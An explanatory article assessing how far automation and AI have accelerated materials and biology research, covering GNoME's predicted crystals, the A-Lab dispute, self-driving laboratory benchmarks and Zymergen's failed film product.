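By 2005 three of Symyx's discoveries were on the market: a catalyst for Dow Chemical, a phosphor (a material that glows when radiation hits it) for the imaging company Agfa, and a polymer for the Japanese electronics supplier JSR. Dow used the catalyst to make a family of flexible plastics called Versify. Adhesives & Sealants Industry's *Dow and Symyx Technologies Commence Alliance Agreement* dates the plastics' launch to early 2004, five or six years after the two companies began working together.

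That was quick for a new material, and catalysts suited the method unusually well. A chemist can judge a catalyst by running a tiny reaction, and a factory needs only a small amount of catalyst to make a lot of plastic. Dow also knew how to make and sell similar plastics.

Symyx then signed larger contracts. ExxonMobil agreed in 2003 to pay at least $200 million over five years, and Dow committed $120 million in 2004. Much of this money was for tools and software. Symyx expected only about 40% of the Dow payments to be for research services, and BioWorld reports that the ExxonMobil deal was for setting up high-throughput laboratories with Symyx's software. A customer with its own machines had less need to hire Symyx.

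Near its peak, Symyx had annual revenue of over $108 million and a value of roughly $750 million, according to AUTM, an association of university technology managers. By its 2008 annual report, the company was describing its expertise as "scientific informatics", meaning software for managing research data. In 2010 it merged with another software firm, Accelrys. Xconomy's *After Assimilating Symyx, San Diego’s Accelrys Sets Ambitious Course for Scientific Software* values the deal at about $175 million and describes Symyx's contribution as its chemical-data and laboratory-notebook software.

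The financial crisis had lowered the value of most companies by then, so the price is a poor measure of how well the science worked. The number of products is a better measure. Three materials in about ten years is respectable for a firm with 275 employees, but it is far less than one would expect if research had become 100 times as fast.

### The promise to halve development times

On 24 June 2011 President Obama announced the Materials Genome Initiative, a federal programme to help companies develop and use new materials twice as fast. The National Science and Technology Council's *Materials Genome Initiative for Global Competitiveness* (2011) adds the aim of doing so "at a fraction of the cost". It gives a baseline of 10 to 20 years from initial research to first use. Its main example is the lithium-ion battery, which scientists proposed in the mid-1970s and which came into wide use in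 the late 1990s. It also cites an earlier National Research Council report that raised the possibility of cutting the time to two or three years.

The council divided the path to market into seven stages: discovery, development, optimisation of properties, design of the product around the material, certification, manufacturing and deployment. It blamed the delays on trial and error and on poor communication between the teams at different stages. It proposed replacing many physical experiments with computer models and having laboratories share their data and software. It acknowledged that the models were weak. Researchers could measure how atoms vibrate over picoseconds (trillionths of a second), but could not work out from this how a material would wear over years.

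Within a few years the government had put more than $250 million into the Initiative, according to the engineering site GlobalSpec. Official reviews, such as *The First Five Years of the Materials Genome Initiative* (2016) from NIST, the US standards institute, consist largely of accomplishments and case studies. The most candid is *Accelerating Materials Innovation* (Friedersdorf and Warren, 2025), by two officials involved in the Initiative, one at the White House and one at NIST. It calls progress on the shared tools and data "uneven" and reports that the approach works best for metals and for new materials close in composition to familiar ones. For other materials, the models are often immature or the measurements they need don't exist. It also reports that researchers get little reward for publishing data.

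Friedersdorf and Warren don't report whether development times have halved, and nobody seems to have measured them. Measuring them would require a list of materials, including those that never came into use, with the dates when research on each began and when any came into use. The loose baseline makes the goal even harder to check, because a project that once took 20 years and now takes ten would still fall within the old range. Physics Magazine still gave 10 to 20 years as the typical time long after 2011.

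The goal implies a rough deadline. If the Initiative had doubled the speed of development from the start, materials first studied in 2011 would have come into use between 2016 and 2021, instead of between 2021 and 2031. A dated list of the materials that its grants supported would therefore already help show whether it is meeting the goal.

The successes among the case studies include new alloys for a US Navy aircraft and for US Mint coins, both of which Friedersdorf and Warren say were developed in a fraction of the usual time. The Navy alloy is Ferrium M54, a steel that the Illinois company QuesTek designed by computer. It is used in the hook that stops a T-45 training jet when it lands on an aircraft carrier. QuesTek also designed Ferrium S53, a rust-resistant steel for landing gear.

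QuesTek designed both steels with a method called CALPHAD. Its users build a database of measured thermodynamic data for simple combinations of elements, then calculate which crystals will form in a more complex alloy at each temperature. This is nearly the opposite of brute-force search, because designers can rule out most recipes by calculation and make only a few test alloys. The steels are good evidence that computer design can shorten development, but QuesTek had begun work on both before the Initiative started in 2011, so they are weak evidence of what it added.

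### Hundreds of thousands of predicted crystals

Computers can also propose compounds that nobody has made. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) describes the largest such effort, a Google DeepMind system called GNoME. It looks for stable crystals, which would not lower their energy by breaking up into other compounds. Researchers had previously identified about 48,000 such crystals by calculation, starting from experimental records and simple substitutions of one element for another.

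GNoME automated this search in rounds:

1. Software generated candidates, more than a billion in all, mostly by swapping elements in known crystals.
2. A neural network estimated each candidate's energy and discarded the ones that looked unstable.
3. A slower calculation based on quantum mechanics, called density functional theory, checked those that remained.
4. The researchers added the results to the network's training data and began again.

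After six rounds, more than 80% of the crystals the network picked passed the check, up from under 6% at the start. The search found 2.2 million structures that were stable compared with everything in the earlier databases. When these were also compared with one another, 381,000 new crystals remained stable. Merchant and colleagues called the result "an order-of-magnitude expansion in stable materials known to humanity".

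This was active learning on an enormous scale, but the test of each prediction was another calculation. A crystal that passes should be stable at absolute zero, but it may be impossible to make or have no practical use. Merchant and colleagues reported that other scientists had independently made 736 of the predicted structures in the laboratory, which shows that the predictions include real compounds. These matches don't give a success rate, because nobody knows how many of the other predicted structures chemists had tried and failed to make.

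The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the list by hand for compounds that were new, credible and useful, and found "scant evidence" of any that were all three (*Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery*, 2024). More than 18,000 entries contained promethium, actinium or protactinium, radioactive elements available only in minute quantities. Another 23,500 contained technetium, neptunium or plutonium. Together these make up about 11% of the list.

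A more serious problem was disorder. GNoME often assigned two nearly identical elements, such as the rare earths terbium and samarium, to separate positions in a crystal. At the temperatures chemists use to make such compounds, the two would almost certainly mix at random, producing a variant of a known compound instead of a new crystal. A calculation at absolute zero does not include this effect of heat.

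Cheetham and Seshadri also drew ten entries at random and found a known structure corresponding to every one. Ten is a small sample, but if only 74% of the entries had such a match, all ten would match only about one time in 20. Merchant and colleagues had counted more than 45,500 new structural types, and artificial ordering probably inflated that number.

The critics' standard of usefulness was hard for a list of predictions to meet, because they call a compound a "material" only if it has some demonstrated use. Merchant and colleagues had identified 528 possible lithium conductors for batteries, but only by calculation. A discovery can also be useful even if its structure type is already known. *Computed materials proposals depart from the structural memory of experimental discovery* (2026) reports that about 83% of the new formulas found by experiment fall into existing structural groups.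 It also finds that the GNoME crystals fit the historical pattern less well than real discoveries, which supports the doubts about credibility.

### What happened when chemists tried to make them

For *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) tried to make 34 compounds that three large databases listed as stable or nearly stable. One database was the Materials Project, to which Google DeepMind (2023) had promised 380,000 of its predictions. The physicists melted the elements together with an electric arc, kept some samples at 1,000 °C for a week, and used X-rays to see what had formed.

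| Result | Compounds |
|---|---|
| A predicted stable structure | 6 |
| A different ordered structure of the same composition | 2 |
| A disordered version of the predicted structure | 10 |
| Another disordered mixture | 1 |
| Several other substances | 11 |
| Not identified, but not the predicted structure | 4 |

Three of the eight successes turned out to be in the literature already. By the strictest standard, which counts only ordered compounds with previously unreported compositions, the experiment produced three new compounds from 34 attempts. Some of the failed attempts might have succeeded with another method of synthesis. But the databases also disagreed about the stability of 14 of the 31 compounds that appeared in more than one of them.

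Di Gianluca and colleagues found that three quick checks would have removed most of the failures. The checks were whether a particular database listed the compound as stable, whether a separate model gave it less than a 20% chance of disorder, and whether a simulation showed that its atoms would hold their positions when they vibrated. Eleven compounds passed all three checks, and eight of those formed, while none of the other 23 formed. They identified this combination after seeing their results, so it needs a test on new compounds. If it holds up, filtering candidates better would raise the success rate more than predicting more of them.

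Chemical knowledge can have the same effect. Di Gianluca and colleagues cite an earlier group that restricted its search to one well-understood family of compounds and made 15 of the 16 it attempted. Another group, working on sulfides and selenides, attempted 15 compounds and made none.

Other results since 2023 are also mixed. In a 2024 talk, Muratahan Aykol, who had worked on GNoME, reported that chemists had used its stability estimates to guide the synthesis of new chlorides. Aykol (2024) gives no figure for the time saved. Microsoft's MatterGen, which generates crystals to meet specified requirements, proposed a compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen. According to *Generative design of inorganic materials* (2026), chemists made a disordered version whose stiffness was within 20% of the prediction. Di Gianluca and colleagues point out that other chemists had already made that version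 in 1971.

The models have trouble generating new types of crystal structure. In *New Crystal Structures Hide in Plain Sight*, Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2026) used ordinary exploratory chemistry to find a new type of crystal in a compound of gadolinium, nickel and tin. MatterGen and another leading model failed to generate it when given the formula, although it consists of two known building blocks stacked together. The chemists also found that an earlier mistake about a related compound had spread through the Materials Project, so the models' training data can contain errors.

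Useful products are scarcer still. GNoME's co-author Ekin Dogus Cubuk suggested that AI might be better at improving known materials than at finding new ones, according to Latitude Media's *The case for using AI to refine existing materials* (2024). MIT's *AI helps design new materials that work in the real world* notes that a large model can now generate millions of designs in minutes, but that this has not brought a huge leap in the number of new materials in products. In May 2025, MIT disavowed a paper that had seemed to be an exception because it had no confidence in the data. The paper, *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024), by an MIT doctoral student, had reported that AI raised the number of materials discovered in a company's laboratory by 44%.

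### The stages after discovery

The first obstacle for most predictions is making a sample. According to *Human and LLM Collaboration for Accelerated Materials Synthesis and Discovery* (2026), predictions now outpace synthesis by orders of magnitude, and automated synthesis tools have not considerably changed the overall rate of discovery. Several groups have built robots to make predicted compounds, with disputed results. Producing a material in larger amounts can also change it. A gram of molten alloy cools quickly throughout, but the middle of a large casting cools slowly, so different crystals may form there.

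Durability tests take time however many samples a laboratory runs. Engineers who design power-station pipes want to know how much stress a steel can bear for 100,000 hours, more than 11 years, without slowly stretching until it breaks. They usually extrapolate from shorter tests at higher stress or temperature, but even those can take years. General Motors began using high-throughput methods to find catalysts for car exhausts in 2002. Nine years later, according to the National Science and Technology Council, it had tested the most promising catalysts on engines and was still considering them for commercial use.

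Certification requires many samples of the finished material. For a critical aircraft part, designers commonly use a strength that at least 99% of the metal will exceed, and they want 95% confidence in that figure. If they assume nothing about how strength varies, they need 299 samples, because if 1% of the metal were weaker than the chosen figure, the chance of finding no weak piece among them would be 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%. Even ten thousand squares on a film can't substitute for these samples, which have to come from several full-size production batches. A laboratory can test the samples in parallel, but the manufacturer must first learn to make the metal reliably.

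Computer models can help with these stages, as CALPHAD did for the aircraft steels. Some newer projects are also trying to connect fast discovery with larger-scale production. In April 2026 a team led by Frederick Baddour at the National Laboratory of the Rockies won federal funding to develop catalysts ten times as fast. Squires reports that the team aims to make thousands of samples a day and scale up catalyst production to kilograms.

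## Robot scientists and self-driving laboratories

Even a laboratory that can make thousands of samples a day needs a way to choose which ones to make. In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses the experiments, machines carry them out, and the results inform the next choice. *Toward self-driving laboratory 2.0 for chemistry and materials discovery* (Lee, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) divides the pace of such a laboratory into three quantities: how many experiments it runs per unit of time, how much information each one gives, and how efficiently the laboratory turns the data into knowledge. Self-driving laboratories are an attempt to increase all three, whereas the screening robots of the 1990s mainly increased the first.

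### The closed loop

Most self-driving laboratories use active learning, in which an algorithm picks each next experiment from the results so far. The commonest form is Bayesian optimisation, which repeats a short cycle:

1. The laboratory runs a few starting experiments, often spread at random over the possible conditions.
2. Software fits a statistical model to the results. For every untried experiment, the model gives a predicted result and an estimate of how far off the prediction might be.
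3. A scoring rule combines the two numbers, and the software picks the experiment or batch with the highest score.
4. Robots run the experiment, instruments measure the outcome, and the software fits the model again.

Suppose a chemist wants the highest possible yield from a reaction, and the best so far is 70%. The model predicts 72% for recipe A, with a standard deviation of 1 point, and 65% for recipe B, with a standard deviation of 12. A popular rule scores each recipe by its expected improvement, the average amount by which it would beat the current best, counting any worse result as zero. If the model's errors follow a bell curve, the score is 2.0 points for A and 2.7 for B. The software tests B first because B has a fair chance of doing much better than A, though it will probably do worse. If B's yield is low, the model's predictions for similar recipes become less uncertain, and the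 software tests A next.

Software that always chose the experiment with the highest predicted result would tend to keep testing close relatives of its first success. Always choosing the most uncertain experiment would use many of the available experiments on poor recipes.

### Adam and Eve

Adam, the first well-known robot scientist, used logic instead of scores. King, Rowland and colleagues (2009) described it in *The Automation of Science* as a room-sized system at Aberystwyth University in Wales that studied yeast. Biologists knew that certain chemical reactions take place in yeast but not which genes encode the enzymes responsible. Adam's software used a logical model of about 1,200 yeast genes and 800 small molecules, along with a gene database, to propose a gene for each of these enzymes. It then predicted what should happen if the proposal was right. Robots took a yeast strain that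 lacked the gene, added particular nutrients and measured how fast the strain grew. If the nutrients affected this strain differently from normal yeast, the result supported the proposal.

Adam could start more than a thousand such experiments a day. It tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes and found support for 12 that had no earlier evidence behind them. King's team then checked one enzyme by hand, purifying the proteins made by three genes that Adam had proposed for it. All three proteins carried out the enzyme's reaction. A literature search showed that other scientists had already found strong evidence, missing from the database, for six of the 20 hypotheses. The team called the new knowledge "modest" but not trivial. But in the University of Cambridge announcement, King argued that automation could make science more efficient and so help it solve society's problems.

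Adam's successor, Eve, looked for drugs against malaria and other tropical diseases. *Cheaper faster drug development validated by the repositioning of drugs* (Williams, Bilsland and colleagues, 2015) describes three stages. Eve first tests a random part of its compound library, then retests the hits at several doses. In the third stage, software fits a model that predicts a compound's activity from its structure, and selects more compounds whose predicted activity is high, uncertain or both. In one run, Eve screened 4,800 compounds and then tested three rounds of 96 selected ones.

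Eve's assays avoided some faults of the 1990s antibiotic screens. The biologists replaced a yeast gene with the parasite's version in one strain and the human version in another, and grew the strains together. A compound passed if it slowed the first strain but not the second, so it had to enter a living cell and spare the human protein. Each assay took one person about a month to build and cost about $15,000.

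Williams and colleagues replayed a complete screen of 14,400 compounds to find out whether selective screening saves money. Their cost model takes the money saved on compounds that Eve doesn't test, then subtracts the value of any missed hits and the cost of the extra learning rounds. In the example they show, the cheapest policy was to test between a third and a half of the library. They expect the best share to be smaller in a larger library. Selective screening beat testing everything under most of the costs they tried, and its advantage is greatest when compounds are expensive relative to the value of a hit.

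A saving of half to two-thirds is useful, but it applies to discovery, which Williams and colleagues concede costs little compared with the later stages of drug development. They argue that late failures are very hard to prevent because human biology is so complex, whereas engineers could automate discovery with existing technology. That is a reason to start with discovery, but it doesn't suggest that medicines would become much cheaper.

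Eve's best-known finding is that TNP-470, an experimental cancer drug, blocks an enzyme of the malaria parasite *Plasmodium vivax*. A test on the purified enzymes confirmed this, and the parasite's enzyme was about 1,000 times as sensitive to the drug as the human version. Other scientists had already shown that TNP-470 acts against a related malaria parasite, including in mice, so only the second target was new. Eve found TNP-470 by brute-force screening of a whole collection of about 1,600 existing drugs, without active learning.

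### A robot that walks the laboratory

*A mobile robotic chemist* (Burger, Maffettone and colleagues, 2020) describes a wheeled robot that carried samples between separate instruments in a laboratory at the University of Liverpool, whereas Adam and Eve were purpose-built installations. The goal was to find mixtures that use light to produce hydrogen from water. The robot ran 688 experiments in eight days, or one every 17 minutes, while a Bayesian search adjusted ten variables. Testing every combination of just three settings per variable would have taken 59,049 experiments, or nearly two years at the same pace.

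The best mixtures were six times as active as the ones the robot started with, but this comparison doesn't show how long a person, or a robot choosing at random, would have taken to find mixtures as active.

### Acceleration and enhancement

Measuring the benefit of active learning takes two searches, one that the algorithm guides and one that follows a reference method. Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs*, define two ways to compare them. The acceleration factor is

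AF = nᵣ / nₐ

where nᵣ is the number of experiments the reference method needs to reach a chosen goal, and nₐ is the number active learning needs. The enhancement factor is

EF(n) = yₐ(n) / yᵣ(n)

where yₐ(n) and yᵣ(n) are the best results that active learning and the reference method have found after *n* experiments each. The first measures how much sooner a laboratory reaches a given result, and the second how much better its result is for the same number of experiments.

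When the reference method is random sampling, simple probability gives the number of experiments it needs. If *F* is the share of all possible experiments that fall short of the goal, the chance that *n* random tries all fall short is *F*ⁿ. For an even chance of a result in the top 1%, *F* is 0.99, and *n* must satisfy

0.99ⁿ = ½

which gives about 69 tries. An acceleration factor of 6 cuts that to about 12.

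A laboratory could get the same benefit by choosing experiments at random and running six times as many. Throughput has often risen by far more than sixfold. Hanak's films, for example, sped up the study of three-element mixtures about 750-fold. Active learning is therefore most valuable for experiments that can't be shrunk or run in large numbers, such as battery tests that occupy expensive equipment for weeks.

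The enhancement factor has a ceiling that depends on the problem. A single random try has an even chance of beating the median result, so no algorithm can achieve an enhancement greater than the best possible result divided by the median. If the strongest design is only 1.2 times as strong as the median one, even a perfect algorithm can't achieve an enhancement above 1.2. The published figures that Adesiji and colleagues collected range from about 1.1, for the toughness of a small structure called a crossed barrel, to 23, for a set of catalysts. The advantage usually peaked after 10 to 20 experiments per variable and then shrank, because random sampling eventually finds good results too.

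### What the benchmarks compare

Adesiji and colleagues found 111 studies of self-driving laboratories, but only about 40% had tried to measure the benefit. The acceleration factors those studies reported ranged from 1.3 to 100, with a median of 6, and tended to be higher when there were more variables to adjust. The studies that didn't measure the benefit may well be the ones where the algorithm helped least, in which case the true median is lower.

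The review lists 33 acceleration factors. Of these, 19 compare an algorithm with random sampling and only two compare it with a person. Seven came from running both the algorithm's search and the reference search in the laboratory. For most of the rest, researchers replayed old results, as Zhang and colleagues did with genetic screens. Replays need no new laboratory work and the best answer is known in advance, but the algorithm can choose only from experiments that somebody has already done.

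The acceleration factor also depends on the target the researchers choose. Gongora and colleagues used a robot to find tough crossed barrels and compared its search with a grid of 600 designs, each tested three times. The factor was 18 when the target was the best result from the grid, but 56 when it was the best result that active learning reached within a time budget. The highest factor in the review, 100, came from MacLeod and colleagues, who simulated a search for better metal films using a model fitted to real data. In the simulation, 100 guided steps did as well as 10,000 random ones.

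How experiments are counted can affect the reported acceleration even more than the goal does. Bateni and colleagues used a self-driving laboratory called Smart Dope to make brighter quantum dots, which are tiny light-emitting crystals. They first ran 150 experiments spread evenly over the possible recipes. The algorithm then beat the best of these in four more rounds, and the review lists an acceleration factor of 37.5 (150 divided by 4). But the algorithm had learned from the first 150 experiments, and if those are included, it needed about as many experiments as the reference method.

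### Experts and calendars

Random sampling is a convenient baseline because anyone can repeat it and its average performance is predictable. But few chemists choose experiments at random. They know which solvents usually work and which temperatures will destroy the product, so they start well ahead of a random search.

Two comparisons with people suggest how much this matters. Nakayama and colleagues simulated the choice of a single temperature for making a material. People took 13 or 14 tries to find the best one and the algorithm took ten, a speedup of only 1.3 times. Shields and colleagues set a harder problem, with ten dimensions, and compared their software with 50 expert chemists on reaction data they had already collected. The chemists' yields were 15% higher over the first five experiments. By the fifteenth, the software was ahead on average, and within 50 experiments it had found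 the best conditions, which none of the chemists found.

An acceleration factor counts experiments and ignores how many can run at once, so it may not reflect the calendar time saved. Suppose a robot can run 96 experiments overnight. It can finish the 69 random tries in one night, while an algorithm that waits for each result needs 12 nights for its 12 experiments. The algorithm has an acceleration factor of 6 but takes 12 times as long. If the laboratory instead has one furnace and each experiment occupies it for a week, the algorithm finishes in 12 weeks and the random search in 69. Choosing experiments in batches is a compromise, and it sacrificed little efficiency in the drug-discovery replays by Jiang and colleagues.

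Calendar time also includes the years spent building a system and the days when it is idle or broken. Very few published comparisons count this time. A fair test would give a team of chemists and a team with a self-driving laboratory the same problem, budget and starting date, and compare their results after a year or two.

### The A-Lab's new materials

The best-known dispute in the field was about what a self-driving laboratory had made, not its speed. The laboratory was the A-Lab, which makes inorganic powders and is run by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the University of California, Berkeley. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, November 2023) reported that the A-Lab had made 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted in 17 days.

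The targets came from the Materials Project database, and the team checked them against predictions by Google DeepMind. For each target, software trained on published syntheses suggested up to five recipes, as a chemist might start from a recipe for a similar compound. Robots weighed and mixed the powders, heated them in a furnace, ground up the product and measured how it scattered X-rays. Other software compared the X-ray pattern with those expected from the target and known compounds. If the target made up less than half of the product, an active-learning program proposed new recipes.

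The program relied on the idea that solid powders usually react two at a time. It recorded which pairs had reacted and what they had formed, so it could skip recipes that would fail the same way. It also avoided intermediate compounds so stable that little energy remained to drive the last step. Its leading example was a calcium iron phosphate, CaFe₂P₂O₉. The first recipes produced two stable phosphates that barely reacted further. The program found a combination of ingredients that avoided them, and the target then made up 75% of the product.

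Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, went through the compounds one by one. These chemists at Princeton and University College London concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They found at least one problem with 35 of the 36 compounds then classed as full successes:

| Problem | Compounds affected, out of 36 |
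|---|---|
| No evidence that the atoms were ordered as predicted | 24 |
| Very poor match between the measured and calculated X-ray patterns | 18 |
| Analysis used a different structure from the predicted one | 8 |
| Compound identified correctly but already known | 3 |

The most common problem was disorder, which Cheetham and Seshadri also found in DeepMind's list of crystals. Leeman and colleagues judged that two-thirds of the successes were probably known compounds in which similar elements mix at random. Five of them contained lead and antimony and belonged to the same family as Naples yellow, a pigment the ancient Egyptians used. For some of these, the ordered and disordered versions have almost identical X-ray patterns, so the A-Lab could not have distinguished them with its measurements.

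Leeman and colleagues also objected that the analysis looked for evidence that the target was present without checking whether known compounds could explain the pattern equally well. Software that omits this check repeats the mistake in every sample, unlike a chemist who misreads a single pattern.

In 2026, *Nature* published an *Author Correction* in which Szymanski and colleagues say that by "new" they had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. Their manual reanalysis of the X-ray patterns, which reviewers checked, upheld 36 of the 40 reported successes and left the other four inconclusive. They also removed a compound that had been in the training data by mistake. The corrected paper, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, no longer has "novel" in its title and reports 36 successes from 57 targets, or 63%.

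The two sides now disagree less than these numbers suggest. The corrected paper counts a target as made if either the ordered or a disordered version forms, so a sample can count as a success even if it is a compound chemists have known since the 1980s. The two sides still disagree about the samples where Leeman and colleagues thought the match was too poor to show anything. Szymanski and colleagues reply that in all 36 cases they can explain the pattern satisfactorily only by including the target, though many samples also contain a lot of by-product.

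In an updated supplement, Szymanski and colleagues list earlier reports of the same or closely related compounds for many of the targets. One of these reports concerns CaFe₂P₂O₉, the only one of the 36 compounds for which Leeman and colleagues found no error. Mineralogists described it as a natural mineral in 2023, after the A-Lab team had submitted its paper.

The A-Lab's synthesis work is still a real achievement. It made 36 compounds without having their published recipes in its training data. Recipes it adapted from the literature produced 30 of them. Active learning improved the yield for nine targets, including six that the first recipes had failed to make. Only 30% of the 353 recipes worked, and the paper gives no acceleration factor because it does not compare the system with a chemist or with recipes chosen at random.

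### Attempts, valid experiments and confirmed claims

The A-Lab dispute would have been shorter if everyone had counted experiments and discoveries separately. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose doing this in *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery*, a review of AI systems that carry out physical experiments. They want laboratories to report how many experiments they attempted, how many were valid, and how many of the resulting claims a new, independent test confirmed. An experiment is valid if the machines did what the plan required and the instruments measured what they were supposed to measure.

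An automated laboratory can fail in three ways that need different repairs, and all three happened at the A-Lab. Over a year and a half, about 0.5% of its samples were lost to broken crucibles, a mechanical failure that better robots could fix. Seven recipes in ten did not produce their target, which calls for choosing experiments better. The claim that the compounds were new failed because nobody had ruled out known compounds, a problem that faster robots and better-chosen experiments would not have fixed. Xu and colleagues argue that a single score hides these differences, and that researchers should compare laboratories by the strength of their evidence instead of by an acceleration factor.

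For both the robot scientist Adam and the A-Lab, the number of experiments is a poor guide to the number of discoveries. Adam's record is small but fairly good. It recorded 26,495 growth curves, which supported 12 new hypotheses, and separate bench tests confirmed three genes for one enzyme. The A-Lab tried 353 recipes, and reanalysis confirmed 36 of the compounds it made, but Leeman and colleagues accept none of them as a new material.

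Bad experiments do more harm in a closed loop than in an ordinary screen, because the software uses their results to choose the next experiments. Adesiji and colleagues simulated searches with varying amounts of random error. When the best result lay on a peak so narrow that a small change in the recipe would miss it, errors greatly increased the number of experiments needed.

### Public investment in 2026

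The A-Lab is still running. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* (2026) reports that it now works through experiments at roughly 100 times the speed of a human researcher. When a rack jams at night, the system alerts a graduate student, who can log in remotely and try to fix it. The A-Lab tested about 21 recipes a day during its initial 17-day run, but over the year and a half covered by the updated supplement it processed 2,455 samples, or between four and five a day. Some of the difference may be due to planned downtime.

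Governments have begun to pay for such laboratories on a larger scale. In December 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, opened a $47 million automated system, supplied by Ginkgo Bioworks, at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in Washington State. It is part of the Genesis Mission, a federal programme that has hundreds of millions of dollars in awards and aims to connect AI models, automated laboratories and the national laboratories' data. Michael Witherell, who directs Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, told Scientific American that the job was to show that AI can double the pace of science.

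PNNL's *Autonomy Accelerates Science on a National Scale* (2026) describes platforms that its scientists are building. One will grow microbes that live without oxygen and will look for conditions in which they produce more organic acids, which industry uses to make medicines, preservatives and cleaning products. Another will search for better ways to recover lithium, cobalt and nickel from waste. The team was still assembling that platform in March 2026. PNNL had already recovered critical minerals from old magnets at laboratory scale, but it credits that work to its materials scientists, not to a self-driving laboratory.

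The largest result Scientific American reports came from a private partnership between OpenAI and Ginkgo. An OpenAI AI agent directed Ginkgo's robots through more than 36,000 different reactions for making proteins without living cells, and cut the protein's cost by 40% compared with a published benchmark. A smaller project at the Innovative Genomics Institute in Berkeley uses a $1 million automated system to isolate microbes from the guts of cattle, in the hope of reducing the methane the animals release. The project has produced terabytes of data and a working model of the microbes, but its scientists are still looking for a way to intervene.

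Neither PNNL nor Scientific American reports that the publicly funded laboratories have produced a product now in use or a finding that a separate group has confirmed. Most of the new facilities are too young for that to count against them. The wider field has made some discoveries, and Adesiji and colleagues cite work on laser materials, mechanical structures and batteries.

PNNL aims to include some autonomy in every experiment within five years. Progress toward this goal would show how widely its scientists use the machines. To show that research had become faster, PNNL would also need to record how long comparable projects took before the machines were introduced.

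## Companies built on automated biology

Companies that sell shares to the public must state in advance what their robots will deliver, which publicly funded laboratories seldom have to do. They must also report their results later. Three firms with large automated biology laboratories joined the US stock market in 2021: Zymergen, which engineered microbes to make new materials; Ginkgo Bioworks, which engineered microbes for other companies; and Recursion, which looked for drugs.

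### Zymergen's search through the genome

Many companies grow microbes in tanks to make products such as citric acid. A microbe that needs slightly less sugar might save $10 to $20 a ton, or $10 to $20 million a year for a company that makes a million tons. Partnership on AI's *Case Study Zymergen* (2021), based on interviews from 2018, reports that conventional teams take eight to ten years to improve a strain and bring it into production.

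Biologists cannot simply design a better strain, because they know too little about the genes. Even in the best-studied microbes, 20 to 35% of genes have no experimentally confirmed function, according to the annual report by Zymergen (2021). The company's solution was to make edits all over the genome and measure what happened:

1. Software proposed hundreds or thousands of edits, such as deleting or inserting a piece of DNA.
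2. Robots built a strain with each edit and grew it in a small well.
3. Instruments measured how fast the strain grew and how much product it made.
4. A statistical model corrected for distortions such as the position of the well on its plate.
5. The best strains went into bench-top fermenters, and the software used all the results to recommend further edits.

Zymergen had built and tested 450,000 edited strains by the time of that report. It typically found that more than 60% of the helpful changes its software identified had no known explanation, even in hindsight.

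Zymergen's managers told the Partnership on AI that the company ran about 1,000 experiments a week, compared with about 100 in a typical laboratory. Its projects took three to five years to achieve what took clients eight to ten. Ten times the throughput therefore made projects only two to three times as fast. If both laboratories kept up those rates, Zymergen needed more than four times as many experiments for the same improvement. The time saved is still valuable, but the figures come from the company, and the consultancy McKinsey, which co-wrote the Partnership's case study, had invested in Zymergen.

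Zymergen also tested its software against one of its own scientists. Each picked 100 strains for a client's project, and the laboratory built them all. The software's picks improved more on average and included the best single strain. The software may have done better partly because it used older results. The chief technology officer said people mostly looked at results from the past three to six months, while the software found useful leads in experiments at least a year old. More advanced models added too little accuracy to justify their cost.

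The hardest problem was predicting how a strain would behave in a factory. Zymergen's wells held about 3 millilitres, and a production tank can hold 100,000 litres, about 33 million times as much. Temperature and pressure vary from one part of a tank to another, and a batch takes four to five days. A strain that does well on a plate may do badly in a tank. Zymergen adjusted the nutrients and timing of its small tests to match larger ones, and trained models to predict the results at full scale. It claimed "a high degree of accuracy" for these predictions but gave no figure.

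### A film that no microbe made

Zymergen's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2021), a draft prospectus, promised new materials in "about half the time and 1/10th of the cost" of traditional methods. It estimated that each product would take five years and $50 million, and compared this with the nine years and roughly $400 million DuPont spent on Kevlar. ICIS's *Zymergen aims to accelerate biopolymers development and scale-up* (2021) reports that the April share sale valued the company at about $3 billion.

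Zymergen's losses since its founding had reached $774 million by the end of 2020, according to GEN. It had one product on the market and ten in development. Even if all 11 had succeeded at no further cost, the losses would have averaged about $70 million per product. Some of the money had paid for client work and for machines that later products could use, but the $50 million per product that Zymergen promised was a forecast rather than a past result.

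Zymergen's product on the market was Hyaline, a transparent film for the touch sensors in foldable screens. Zymergen's software had helped identify the film's key ingredient, but the company bought that ingredient from a supplier and planned to switch to a version made by microbes in 2022.

In August 2021 Zymergen announced that it expected no product revenue that year and very little the next. Its chief executive left, and the shares fell 76% in a day. Greenwood (2021), in *Stock of US biotech firm Zymergen falls 76% on product sales warning*, reports that several important customers had trouble using Hyaline in their manufacturing, and that the market for foldable screens looked smaller than expected.

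The SEC found that Zymergen had reason to expect this. According to its *Order Instituting Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2024), the company told investors that the display market for its Hyaline film was worth over $1 billion, while its own sales team estimated $42 million to $100 million. More than 99% of the larger figure came from two uses for which Zymergen had already tried and failed to sell the film. The finance team had assumed a price of $100 per square metre for those uses, although the leading films cost about $20. Zymergen settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

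The failure of Hyaline, Zymergen's electronics film, is weak evidence against automated strain engineering, because no engineered microbe made the film. Zymergen misjudged its customers, prices and the size of the market. Its strain work had some success, including an up to 20-fold increase in the yield of enzymes for making mRNA vaccines. But the failure does count against the promise to investors, because faster experiments don't shorten the 6 to 18 months that an electronics company typically takes to qualify a new film, or make the company want it. The method also had its own problems. Zymergen dropped an insect repellent partly because it couldn't make and distribute the product at a competitive price.

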